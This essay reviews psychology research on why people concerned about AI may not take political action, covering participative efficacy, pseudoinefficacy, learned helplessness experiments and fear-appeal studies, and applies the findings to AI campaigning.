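Few people do sums like these before deciding whether to join a campaign. The closest concept to p in psychology is participative efficacy, the sense that one's own part matters. Martijn van Zomeren, Tamar Saguy and Fabian Schellhaas proposed it in *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts*. People who are confident that their group can win are more likely to take part, although Olson's reasoning implies that they should be the first to leave the work to others. Other psychologists had explained this by loyalty to the group or anger on its behalf, but the three argued that people may also believe their own contribution helps.

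This belief is less exact than p in the formula. A woman who marches with 50,000 others may feel that she contributed a fifty-thousandth of the march, although it would have had the same effect without her. She may have a different idea of what it means to contribute from that of an economist, who might call her mistaken. *From who we are to what we are willing to do* (2025), which examines activism in Chile and Italy, notes that researchers have rarely compared the different kinds of efficacy, so it is hard to say how much this one matters.

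People's sense of what makes a difference can be badly wrong. Asutay, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2023), in *Affective responses drive the impact neglect in sustainable behavior*, asked 555 people to rate 38 ways of cutting their carbon emissions. Across the 38 actions, perceived impact barely correlated with actual savings (0.04) but correlated strongly with how good the action made people feel (0.62). Only one person in ten gave ratings that clearly tracked the real savings. There are no comparable measurements for AI, and even experts could not say how much each action helps. People who are sure that writing to a politician about AI is useless, or sure that it helps, may be judging by how it makes them feel.

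### Pseudoinefficacy

Feelings can also make useful help seem pointless. In one experiment, people were less willing to send clean water that could save 4,500 lives to a refugee camp of 250,000 people than to one of 11,000. A later paper, *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015), is named for this illusion of being ineffective, which arises when people think about those they cannot help.

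In one experiment, 94 Swedish students received 70 kronor for completing a survey, and then a letter from a charity. Some students read about one hungry child, while others read about two and learned that their money would go to only one of them. On average, the students were willing to give 26.5 kronor when there was one child and 20.2 when there were two, although a donation would help one child in either case.

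The students may have disliked not knowing which child would get the money. In a second experiment, some participants saw a girl called Nayani, whom they could help, next to six children they could not help. These participants expected less of a "warm glow" from giving than people who saw Nayani alone (2.5 against 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 7). This experiment and the later ones measured feelings, not donations, so there is little evidence that people actually give less.

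In a larger experiment with 543 Americans, the expected warm glow from helping one child averaged 54.9 out of 100 when the child appeared alone, 50.8 when the child appeared with one other who could not be helped, and 47.1 with six others who could not be helped. These differences are small compared with the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of over 30 points. When separate groups rated helping two children, adding a third who could not be helped did not lower the ratings.

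The last two experiments help explain the effect. When the researchers replaced the six unreachable children with neutral shapes, the warm glow was about the same as for one child alone. Unpleasant pictures unrelated to the child reduced it about as much as the six children had. People evidently enjoyed helping less because they felt bad, not because they had calculated that their help was too small to matter.

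Something similar could happen with AI. A mother who has persuaded her son's school to adopt sensible rules on chatbots might be proud of this until she reads an article about human extinction, even though her achievement is the same size as before. But her case differs from Nayani's, because Nayani would eat whether or not the other six did, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill the pupils too. If the mother thinks a catastrophe is likely within a few years, she has some reason to value the school's rules less.

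### Telling people that influence is unequal

Campaigners often try to rouse people by telling them that the rich and powerful control everything. On AI, they might warn that a few billionaires are deciding everyone's future. In *Does rhetoric about political inequality reduce citizen engagement?*, Levine and Stiles (2016) tested messages about the power of the rich on Americans who were searching Google for how to register to vote.

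They worked with Long Distance Voter, a non-profit organisation whose most successful advertisement described registering as quick, easy and free. In June 2016 they ran four experiments of 9 to 12 hours each. In each experiment, Google randomly showed either that advertisement or one with a different second line:

| New second line | Clicks on the usual advertisement | Clicks on the new one | Relative change |
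|---|---|---|---|
| "Wealthy Buying Elections" | 7.3% | 3.9% | −47% |
| "The System is Rigged" | 8.1% | 4.5% | −44% |
| "Your Voice is Not Yet Being Heard" | 13.6% | 10.8% | −21% |
| "Be Heard this Election" | 8.2% | 7.7% | −6% (may be chance) |

Removing the words "quick, easy, & free" probably does not explain the drops, because "Be Heard this Election" replaced them too and did about as well as the usual advertisement. Levine and Stiles also added "Join millions who agree" to the first two messages, but people still clicked on them less than on the usual one.

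These effects are large, but the action measured was very small. Some people may have taken "The System is Rigged" for a partisan slogan and registered through another search result, which Levine and Stiles could not see. They therefore showed the same advertisements to 515 people in an online survey and asked how likely they were to vote that November. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was 0.85 after the usual advertisement and between 0.74 and 0.77 after the three messages about unequal influence. Only about 100 people saw each advertisement, so these results are uncertain, and the drop for "The System is Rigged" could easily be due to chance.

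"Wealthy Buying Elections" also raised the priority people gave to limits on campaign spending (0.71 against 0.63). They became more concerned about the problem and less inclined to vote, as the weaker version of the claim about powerlessness predicts. The results don't support the stronger version, in which concern fades, but a survey taken minutes after someone reads an advertisement could hardly detect slow fading. Levine and Stiles also never asked people how much influence they felt they had, so powerlessness is a plausible but unmeasured explanation for the results.

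Messages can also discourage people by making action seem a greater sacrifice. Levine (2015) argues in *American Insecurity* that appeals about economic hardship are "self-undermining" because they remind people how little money and time they can spare. According to Levine's account of the evidence, reproduced in Hot Air's *Don't talk about those unpaid bills* (2015), among people who faced or might face financial insecurity, those who saw or heard such language were 24% to 45% less likely to donate than those who got only basic information. Information not directly about household finances did not reduce donations. Levine and Kline's *When Does Self-Interest Motivate Political Engagement?* describes a similar pattern for climate change, in which people who already face related hardships become more concerned but less willing to spend money or time on activism.

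An AI campaign that warns illustrators about losing their income and then asks them for $20 could run into this problem. The illustrators might think the campaign has a good chance of succeeding and still keep the $20, because the warning has raised C in the formula without changing p. To an observer, they would look the same as people who had given up.

Anspach and Draguljić (2025), in *Efficacy and Action*, tested messages from invented campaign groups in two experiments, with 685 and 852 people. Messages about what an individual or a social group could achieve raised people's sense of efficacy the most. These messages often made people say they would support the campaign, but led to actual support only in limited circumstances.

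### Reasons to act anyway

Many people vote, march and sign petitions without expecting to be decisive. Kosnik (2009), in *Regarding Voting for Charity's Sake*, suggested that people may vote for a simpler reason than a hypothetical charity value. One obvious candidate is duty, which one reader of Gelman's post expressed as "because I am nobody special, and if I don't vote, why should anyone?" Duty may explain voting better than it explains activism on AI, because many people grow up thinking that good citizens vote, but hardly anyone learns to see writing to a senator about AI as a duty. Duty is also a suspiciously convenient explanation, since a strong enough sense of duty can explain any action.

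Some people act to express what they believe, much as football fans cheer at a television. An illustrator may join a protest against AI because keeping quiet would feel like consent. Pessimism about the result does not weaken this motive, though it may lead her to choose the protest that feels best over the one most likely to work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave another reason to act, arguing that people who vote for a winning candidate share the credit for the victory even if the candidate wins by thousands of votes.

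Some people dispute the claim that one person's effort changes nothing. Outside elections, outcomes often depend on thresholds. Suppose a senator's staff raise an issue with her each time they receive another 100 letters about it. In every hundred letters, 99 achieve nothing and one prompts a conversation that would not otherwise have happened. A writer who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in 100 chance of sending that letter, so on average each letter produces a hundredth of a conversation. The argument fails if the staff throw the letters away, or if so few people write that the count will never reach 100.

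Opinion polls have thresholds too. Gelman notes that in the 1950s, a single respondent in a Gallup poll of 1,000 people had a real chance of moving a published result from 49% to 50%. Polls are now so common that a single answer matters much less.

People also influence each other. Suppose every two people who write letters about AI persuade, on average, one more person to write, and those new writers persuade others at the same rate. Each original letter then leads to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 letters in total. This doubles the writer's expected effect, but doubling the value of an action worth a tenth of a cent doesn't make it worthwhile. Discouragement can spread in the same way, so someone who tells all her friends that writing is pointless may prevent more than just her own letter.

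## Learned helplessness and its revised explanation

Learned helplessness occurs when people repeatedly fail to prevent something bad and then stop trying, even where they could succeed. People can also give up without this experience, as when they conclude that a letter to a senator is futile without ever having sent one. Commentators often apply learned helplessness to politics. PsyPost's *A nation exhausted*, for example, uses it to explain why Americans stop paying attention. The idea comes from experiments on dogs in the 1960s. Two of the psychologists who ran them have since concluded that they got the explanation backwards.

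### Three groups of dogs

In *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them electric shocks that they could neither avoid nor stop. A day later, they put each dog in a box divided by a shoulder-high barrier. The lights dimmed ten seconds before a shock came through the floor. The dog could avoid the shock by jumping the barrier in that time, or end it by jumping later. Of eight dogs that had received 64 five-second shocks in the hammock, five never escaped in ten trials, compared with one of eight that had received none.

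The passive dogs were physically able to jump, and some did so between trials. A stronger shock in the box made little difference, so they had not simply got used to the shocks. Dogs that the researchers had temporarily paralysed during the first session also did badly, which suggests that the passive dogs had not just learned in the hammock to hold themselves in a way that eased the pain.

This left open whether the shocks themselves or the lack of control had made the dogs passive. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated the two with three groups of eight dogs:

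| Group | First session, in the hammock | Dogs that failed at least 9 of 10 trials in the box | Average failures out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapable shock | Pressing a panel with the head ended each shock | 0 of 8 | 2.6 |
| Inescapable shock | Pressing the panel did nothing | 6 of 8 | 7.3 |
| No shock | None | 1 of 8 | 2.3 |

Each inescapable shock lasted as long as the first group had taken, on average, to end the corresponding shock. The two groups therefore received almost the same shocks and differed only in whether they could stop them. Their results differed greatly, although the groups were very small.

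In a second experiment, nine dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they received inescapable shocks in the hammock. In the hammock, they kept pressing the useless panels more than dogs without that earlier success. When they returned to the box on the third day, they escaped about as well as dogs that had never had inescapable shocks. Another nine dogs, which couldn't escape the shocks in their first session in the box, were not protected, so the protection came from having had control rather than from familiarity with the box. Seligman and Maier called this protection immunization.

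### Control as a difference in probabilities

Seligman and Maier's definition of control compares how likely an outcome is with and without an action:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

An animal has no control over the outcome if ΔP is zero for everything it can do. ΔP was close to 1 for a dog in the first group, because a shock was almost certain to end at once if the dog pressed the panel and unlikely to end at once otherwise. For a dog in the second group, ΔP was zero. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) points out that an animal has to keep track of both probabilities. If it noticed only what followed its own actions, it could not tell an effect from a coincidence.

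The same definition applies to a citizen. Suppose bills to regulate AI pass 20% of the time without a public campaign and 22% of the time with one. ΔP is two percentage points, so campaigners have some control. But a researcher would need about 6,500 bills with a campaign and another 6,500 without to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Someone who watched only 100 of each would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing the bills with campaigns pass less often.

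Real bills are even harder to learn from, because nobody sees the same bill both with and without a campaign. If campaigners concentrate on bills that are in trouble, those bills may fail more often than others even if every campaign helped. One person's letter also makes far less difference than a whole campaign. To detect a difference of 0.2 points instead of two, the researcher would need about 630,000 bills of each kind.

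Citizens therefore cannot learn from personal experience whether political action works, at least when its effect is this small. A woman who has written ten letters without success has almost no evidence that letters are useless, just as a victory right after her first letter would have given her almost no evidence that they work. She may well draw a firm conclusion in either case, but it will come more from the news, her friends and her general view of politics than from anything she could have observed.

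People learn more easily from experience when the effect is large. If a council had a 20% chance of blocking a data centre when residents didn't object, and objections raised that chance to 60%, about 23 cases with objections and 23 without would be enough to detect the effect. Readers of a regional newspaper might hear of that many.

### From dogs to people

Hiroto (1974) repeated the three-group experiment with college students, using loud noise instead of shocks. Some students could stop the noise by pressing a button four times, some could not stop it, and some heard none. All then faced a noise they could stop by moving a lever from one side of a box to the other. The typical student who had been unable to stop the first noise sat and listened to this one.

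Hiroto also told some students that the second task depended on skill and others that it depended on chance. Those who thought it was chance were more helpless, although the lever worked equally well for everyone. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that the effect carried over between different kinds of task. Unsolvable problems made people worse at escaping noise, and inescapable noise made them worse at solving anagrams.

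Unlike dogs, people who find themselves helpless ask why. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) revised the theory to centre on their answers. The paper describes a father whose child has leukaemia and who comes to believe that neither he nor anyone else can do anything about it, which it calls universal helplessness. It also describes a student who studies endlessly, fails anyway and decides that he is stupid. His helplessness is personal, because he thinks other students could pass. According to the theory, both men stop trying, but only the student thinks less of himself.

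People make this comparison with their peers. A mathematics graduate student who struggles with topology takes no comfort from knowing that most people can't do it either. Citizens who think their neighbours are as powerless over AI as they are therefore have universal helplessness, even if they think the chief executive of an AI company could change the course of AI.

Abramson and colleagues also distinguished causes that last from causes that pass, and causes that affect many areas of life from causes that affect only one. Applied to AI, their theory makes different predictions for people who all say they have no influence:

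| "I can't influence AI because..." | Lower self-esteem? | Will it last? | Will it spread to other issues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm hopeless at persuading anyone" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I don't understand computers" | Yes | Yes | Only to other technology |
| "politicians never listen to people like us" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "nobody can stop this particular technology" | No | Yes | No |
| "Congress can't think about anything but the election" | No | Until the election | Yes, until then |

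The remedies differ too. A workshop on writing to politicians might help the first person but would do nothing for the third, who needs politicians to start listening.

It is less clear that people stop trying when they don't blame themselves. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* (1976) found that depressed people who had failed at a set of problems did much better on later anagrams if they blamed the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence, and concluded that failure alone is not enough to make people helpless. But Abramson and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Abramson in which both kinds of helplessness made people try less. The disagreement matters for AI because people who feel powerless over it probably blame governments and companies more than themselves. If the 1976 result is the better guide, many of them would still act when they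 saw a chance to.

### Why the psychologists changed their minds

According to the original theory, animals learn that nothing they do matters, expect the same in future and so stop trying. The theory never explained why this learning would wear off within two or three days. Baratta and colleagues now hold the opposite view, that prolonged adversity produces passivity by itself and animals learn that they have control.

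Their evidence comes mainly from rats. Some rats could stop shocks to the tail by turning a wheel, while others received identical shocks but had a wheel that did nothing. The shocks excite cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem that releases serotonin. When these cells are very active, they increase fear and inhibit escape. If a rat can stop the shocks, part of its prefrontal cortex detects that it has control and reduces the cells' activity.

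Two experiments make this account convincing. In one, researchers switched off the relevant part of the prefrontal cortex in rats that had control over the shocks. The rats turned the wheel as well as ever, but later failed to escape in a new situation, as though they had never had control. In the other, researchers activated the same area in rats that had no control, and these rats later escaped well. The rats' later behavior depended more on whether this area was active during the shocks than on whether they had control.

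The new account also explains why the passivity fades but the protection lasts. The brainstem cells stay oversensitive for only a few days, whereas learning control changes the prefrontal circuit for much longer. Adolescent rats that had stopped shocks were still protected as adults, 56 days later. Control also gave rats an advantage beyond protection when Baratta's group made them compete for a single warm spot on a cold floor a week after the shocks. Rats that had been able to stop the shocks held the spot longer than the others, while the rats without control did no worse than rats that had received no shocks.

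Most of this research used male rats. Control did not protect female rats, apparently because they learned to turn the wheel as a habit, without using the part of the brain that tracks whether an action works. When the researchers blocked a dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex, control protected the females too. Individual animals also vary a great deal. *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* cites a study in which only 22% of mice became helpless. The original account still appears in the literature, for instance in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, a 2024 review.

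### Do citizens learn to give up?

If the revised account carries over to people, passive citizens may have started out that way, rather than learning passivity from defeat as in the popular story. We would then need to explain why other citizens are active. Perhaps they once got a dangerous junction fixed or won a dispute with an employer, and so keep trying even when their efforts in national politics achieve nothing.

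That idea goes well beyond the evidence. The rats became passive after dozens of painful shocks, which are hardly comparable to reading worrying headlines about AI. National politics also rarely offers people control that they could detect. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, suggest that people could be trained to perceive control, but only as a hypothesis about treating depression.

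The older theory applies no better. In Overmier and Seligman's experiment, dogs tested a day after the shocks typically took 50 seconds to jump the barrier. Dogs tested after two days took 24 seconds, which was not reliably slower than the 16 seconds taken by dogs that had received no shocks. Seligman and Maier found that five of their six helpless dogs still failed every trial a week later, but those dogs had already failed in the same box the day after the shocks, and being back in it may have revived their passivity. In rats the effect can last up to a week, according to *Encore*, a review of animal models of depression.

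Abramson and colleagues propose that people might stay helpless for years if they blame something permanent. Researchers can't easily test this in the laboratory, because they normally tell participants afterwards that the problems were unsolvable, partly so that participants don't go home feeling helpless.

A more basic difficulty is that most people have probably never tried to influence AI policy. A truck driver who has never contacted anyone about self-driving trucks can't have learned from failure that doing so is useless. He may have generalised from years of employers and officials ignoring him, which would be global learned helplessness. But he may also have picked up the idea from the news, or worked out that one letter is unlikely to matter.

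A person who feels powerless may also be right. Learned helplessness is a distortion only when people fail to notice control they could have. Gunderson (2023), in *Powerless, Stupefied, and Repressed Actors Cannot Challenge Climate Change*, argues that *real* helplessness, a social condition that leaves people powerless, is a strong barrier between concern about the climate and effective action. On that view, the remedy would be to give people more influence, and it would be a mistake to persuade them that they already have more than they think.

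### Studies outside the laboratory

Few researchers have measured learned helplessness in connection with public issues. *Look Who Is Disaffected Now*, a doctoral dissertation by Farhart (2017), is about its political causes and consequences in the United States. The study closest to the claim about concern and powerlessness is about the environment. In *Learned Helplessness Moderates Links Between Environmental Concern and Behavior*, Landry, Milfont and colleagues (2017) measured helplessness as a personality trait in 355 young adults. The trait affected how strongly people's concern was linked to their conservation behaviour, their willingness to join an activist group and their desire to defend natural resources. Steven Arnocky, one of the researchers, told Nipissing University that people who feel helpless may be much less likely to act "even if they are very concerned about the environment".

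This supports the weaker version of the claim, in which concern stays high but people don't act on it. It provides little evidence about the stronger version, since the people studied were still concerned. A trait measure also doesn't show that anyone *learned* to be helpless from failed attempts to protect the environment, because people who have always been pessimistic about their own abilities would score high as well.

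Other studies measure something close to helplessness. PsyPost's *New study on despair and voter turnout has troubling implications* describes research in which people who reported consistently bad mental health days were less likely to vote, even after accounting for age, education and income. This despair may have nothing to do with politics. Hassell and Settle argue that stress keeps people from voting only if they aren't in the habit of it. This resembles immunization, but their explanation is that voting is one more demand on new voters whose lives are already difficult.

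Scales of political control can also miss what people believe about acting together. *Walk This Way* (Potoczek, 2021) notes that measures of political self-efficacy cover what individuals think they can achieve on their own, whereas the sociopolitical control scale refers to "we, the voters". Scores on the second scale predict voting, writing to politicians and boycotting products. A person could score low on the first scale and high on the second. The dog experiments have no equivalent, since each dog faced the shocks alone.

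A city could run something closer to the original experiment by randomly dividing its neighbourhoods into three groups. In the first, residents would vote on how to spend a small budget, and the vote would decide. In the second, they would also vote, but officials would ignore the result and copy the spending of a neighbourhood in the first group. The third group would have no vote. A year later, the city would invite everyone to a hearing on AI in schools. If people learn helplessness, residents whose votes were ignored should be the least likely to come. If they learn control, residents whose votes counted should be the most likely to come, with little difference between the other two groups, as with the rats and the warm spot.

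## Fear when no remedy is in sight

People who are frightened by a threat and see nothing they can do about it may find it easier to stop thinking about it or to decide that it isn't real, even if they have never tried to prevent it. The communication researcher Kim Witte included this idea in her extended parallel process model in 1992. The free-rider problem and learned helplessness mainly explain why worried people do nothing, but Witte's model also explains how their worry could fade, which is the stronger version of the claim about AI.

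### Witte's model step by step

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* (Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard, 2021) describes two judgements in Witte's model. People first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message. Otherwise they become afraid and judge whether the remedy would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the remedy seems adequate, they act against the danger (danger control). If it doesn't, they deal with their fear instead (fear control).

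Fear control takes several forms. Someone frightened by an article on AI might skip the next one (avoidance), push the thought away (suppression) or call the article exaggerated (denial). She might also accept the facts but reassure herself that engineers will surely solve the problem (reappraisal). Moussaoui and colleagues included a similar excuse, that doctors will find a cure, in a questionnaire on unhealthy habits.

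Suppose a bus driver with two children reads an article saying that AI companies may soon build systems that nobody can control and that could kill everyone. One version of the article ends there. The other adds that her state senate will vote next month on mandatory safety tests, that her senator is undecided, and that his office counts calls from voters, and it gives the office's phone number.

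| What she asks herself | Warning alone | Warning with the phone number |
|---|---|---|
| How bad would it be? | We would all die | We would all die |
| Could it happen to me? | Yes, as much as to anyone | Yes, as much as to anyone |
| Would anything prevent it? | Nothing I know of | Safety tests might |
| Could I do my part? | What part? | Yes, it's a two-minute call |
| Predicted reaction | Fear control: she stops reading or decides it's all hype | Danger control: she calls |

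The second version could easily fail at the third question. In the model, people weigh efficacy against threat, and few threats are greater than human extinction, so "might" may not be enough.

Witte's model does not specify how much efficacy it takes to outweigh a given threat, and the two have no common scale, so any single case is easy to explain afterwards. If the driver calls, efficacy must have outweighed the threat, and if she doesn't, it must not have. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving similar people different messages and comparing what they do.

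Polls can't easily detect fear control. If the driver decides that the article was hype, she will tell a pollster that AI doesn't worry her much, but so will a neighbour who studied the arguments calmly and found them weak.

### Does fear backfire?

A fear appeal is a message that tries to frighten people into acting. To combine experiments on fear appeals, reviewers convert each result to a common measure, *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If *d* is 0.3, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 62% of those who did not.

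Three reviews have shaped the debate. Witte and Mike Allen concluded in 2000 that fear appeals work only when they come with an efficacy message. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, set strict conditions. They counted only experiments that varied both the threat and the efficacy and then measured what people did, and only six qualified. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, included far more: 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in total. Some of the figures below come from a later review, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, in which Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) summarised the earlier ones:

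| Review | Effect of... | Measured on | Comparisons | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | Telling people that the action works | Behaviour | 12 | 0.26 |
| Witte and Allen | Telling people that they can do it | Behaviour | 11 | 0.25 |
| Peters and colleagues | High rather than low efficacy in a strong fear appeal | Behaviour | 6 | 0.31 |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any fear appeal | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 248 | 0.29 |
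| Tannenbaum and colleagues | A fear appeal with an efficacy statement | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour | 92 | 0.43 |

All three reviews found that fear appeals work better when people believe in a remedy, but they disagree about what happens when people don't. Tannenbaum and colleagues considered a strong hypothesis, that fear without an efficacy statement backfires, and a weak one, that it merely works less well. Their data supported only the weak one. If the 92 samples with an efficacy statement averaged 0.43 and all 248 averaged 0.29, the rest must have averaged roughly 0.2, which is smaller but still positive. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

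Peters and colleagues were much less encouraging. In their six experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. In 2018 the same three researchers and two colleagues criticised the popular faith in fear appeals. They argued that studies of frightening pictures on cigarette packets had ignored whether smokers felt able to quit. According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, a study of an accident prevention programme, many replies soon followed, accusing them of a one-sided reading of the evidence.

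Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Peters and colleagues had good reason to insist on measuring behaviour, because people often don't do what they intend to. Evidence about behaviour is scarce, though. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found only one that measured behaviour, and in that study a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Six experiments are too few to show whether a message does harm or has no effect. The larger reviews don't show that fear itself caused the effects, since only 71 of the 248 studies measured how frightened people were.

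More importantly for AI, people can know that a remedy exists even when a message doesn't mention one. Witte and Allen pointed out that people who get no efficacy information fall back on what they already believe. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung knows that quitting would help, even if the packet doesn't say so. The bus driver knows of no such remedy for AI. The figure of roughly 0.2 therefore comes largely from people who had a remedy in mind, and it may be too optimistic for those who don't.

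Some experimenters have told people that a remedy does not work well, for example that breast self-examination is not a very effective way to detect cancer. Bigsby and Albarracín coded such messages separately in a review of 158 comparisons with 19,736 people. Fear appeals worked better when they included evidence that the recommended action works, but casting doubt on the action did not make them reliably worse. Assuring people that they could carry out the action also made no difference, perhaps because most people already know they can get vaccinated or put on sunscreen.

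This is the best evidence against a backfire, but it has two weaknesses. First, Dolores Albarracín worked on both this review and the one with Tannenbaum, and they share many experiments, so they are not independent. Second, a woman who loses faith in breast self-exams can still ask for a mammogram, but people who lose faith in AI regulation may have no other remedy.

Moussaoui and colleagues looked for fear control directly. They showed Red Cross videos about heart disease, cancer and other illnesses to 230 people in Mexico and Chile, all with at least one unhealthy habit. Some also got practical advice, such as how to do squats and what counts as a serving of vegetables. The advice made no detectable difference to how capable people felt or whether they intended to change. People who pushed the subject out of their minds had weaker intentions, as Witte would expect. But those who felt more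 capable were *more* inclined to call the information exaggerated, which is the opposite of what her model predicts. (The measure of denial had only two questions and was not very reliable.)

Most of this research is about health behaviour that individuals control. A tetanus vaccine protects whoever gets it, even if nobody else is vaccinated, and takes one visit to a clinic. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work better for such one-time actions than for repeated ones. A call to a senator is also a single action, but it protects nobody by itself. The health experiments are some evidence of how people react to fear, but warnings about AI probably affect people's actions less than health warnings do.

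### An alarming message in 63 countries

Climate change is closer to AI, because no individual can prevent it. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a literary passage instead.

Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and chose whether to share a post on social media. Finally, they could have real trees planted by doing a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page earned one tree, up to eight.

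The alarming message increased willingness to share the post by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. It also lowered support for climate policies among people who already doubted climate change or were unsure about it.

Average belief in climate change did not fall after any of the 11 interventions, and the most successful one, which made climate change feel closer, raised it by only 2.3 points out of 100. If the alarming message had driven many people into denial, average belief should have fallen. The drop in policy support among doubters looks more like denial, but they are unlikely to have been terrified by the message and may just have resented it.

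The tree-planting result fits the idea of powerlessness better. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that a vivid picture of the danger may have made planting a few trees seem futile. They also found that the interventions that reduced planting took the longest, so people may have run out of time or patience. Some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for length. But people also planted fewer trees after writing a letter for a child to read in the future, and after reading an appeal to work together. Neither is very frightening, so fear is probably not the main reason.

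The post that people shared was a tip about cutting food emissions by eating less meat and dairy. Those who had just read the alarming message were more willing to pass on a remedy, which suggests they hadn't given up. But sharing takes one click, while the tree task took real effort. The study measured behaviour but not efficacy, so it can't show whether anyone felt powerless.

*Tipping points ahead* (Formanski, Pein and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 381 people, most of them Germans in their twenties. Some saw a graph of temperatures rising steadily if emissions continued, others saw a graph of temperatures rising faster and faster, and the rest read a general warning or saw no message. Neither graph lowered people's confidence in their own actions or in what people could achieve together. Participants could also pledge part of a €50 voucher, which they might win in a lottery,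 to environmental groups. Those who saw a graph pledged about €7 more than those who saw no message.

That is limited evidence against a backfire. The graphs did not make people feel worse about climate change, probably because they already felt about as bad as the scale allowed (6.3 out of 7). The experiment therefore shows how worried people respond to more bad news, but not what happens when people become much more afraid.

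### Warnings about AI

Experiments on AI warnings have mostly measured opinions. In the largest set, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias and misinformation. The three experiments took place in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, others saw headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group saw none.

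The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall. In the second experiment, people who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference close to the threshold for statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. But there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on treating AI as human, notes that the experiments covered only individuals, so talk of catastrophe might still draw funding and regulators' attention away from present harms.

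The results are also relevant to fear control. People who dealt with their fear by denial should have rated the existential danger lower after the frightening headlines, but on average the ratings went up. However, the headlines may not have frightened people much, and ratings collected straight afterwards can't show whether people avoided the subject the next day. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how powerful they thought AI was, but not how much influence people had over it. They also included a petition for responsible AI development, which is close to a measure of behaviour, but their article reports only the risk ratings in detail.

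In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people react more strongly when the danger seems near. They surveyed 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Some were told that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group was given no date. According to *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a summary by Menon's university, UC Merced, reading any of the forecasts made people slightly more worried about unemployment but did not change their support for retraining or a basic income.

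In Witte's terms, a closer date should make people feel more at risk and so push them towards either action or fear control, but neither happened. Only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about job loss, and Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than the earlier dates. If so, people given the 2026 forecast stopped at the first judgement and never looked for a remedy. But the three forecasts did not differ reliably in how much they alarmed people, so the apparently larger effect of the 2060 forecast could be chance. The experiment also does not appear to have measured efficacy, and people who support a policy in a survey may not act on it.

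*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and picked the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, followed by children, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

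This test can't show that warnings about extinction fail to move people. In a forced ranking, some theme has to come last, even if all six would persuade people to act or none would. The study had no control group and measured neither efficacy nor actual behaviour. The researchers work for campaigning and policy organisations and argue for building a movement around everyday harms, so they had an interest in the result, though they acknowledged several of the study's limits.

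Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low ranking partly by terror management theory, on which people defend themselves against reminders of death. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions of the theory on health messages, 89 of which mentioned death, and none held up. (None of the three was simply that people shun messages about death, so this counts only weakly against the explanation.)

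Two other explanations come from Witte's model. People may believe that AI could kill them but see no remedy, or they may think the danger too unlikely to be worth a petition. The second has more support, because Hoes and Gilardi found that people rated existential harms as clearly less likely than present ones. A campaign would need to give people who doubt the danger better evidence that it is real, but more such evidence could make things worse for people who already believe in it and feel helpless.

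The success of the jobs theme is also less promising than it looks. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat from AI as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is danger control in Witte's sense, because they have found a remedy and intend to use it. But a paralegal who retrains as an electrician protects only herself and does not change how companies develop AI.

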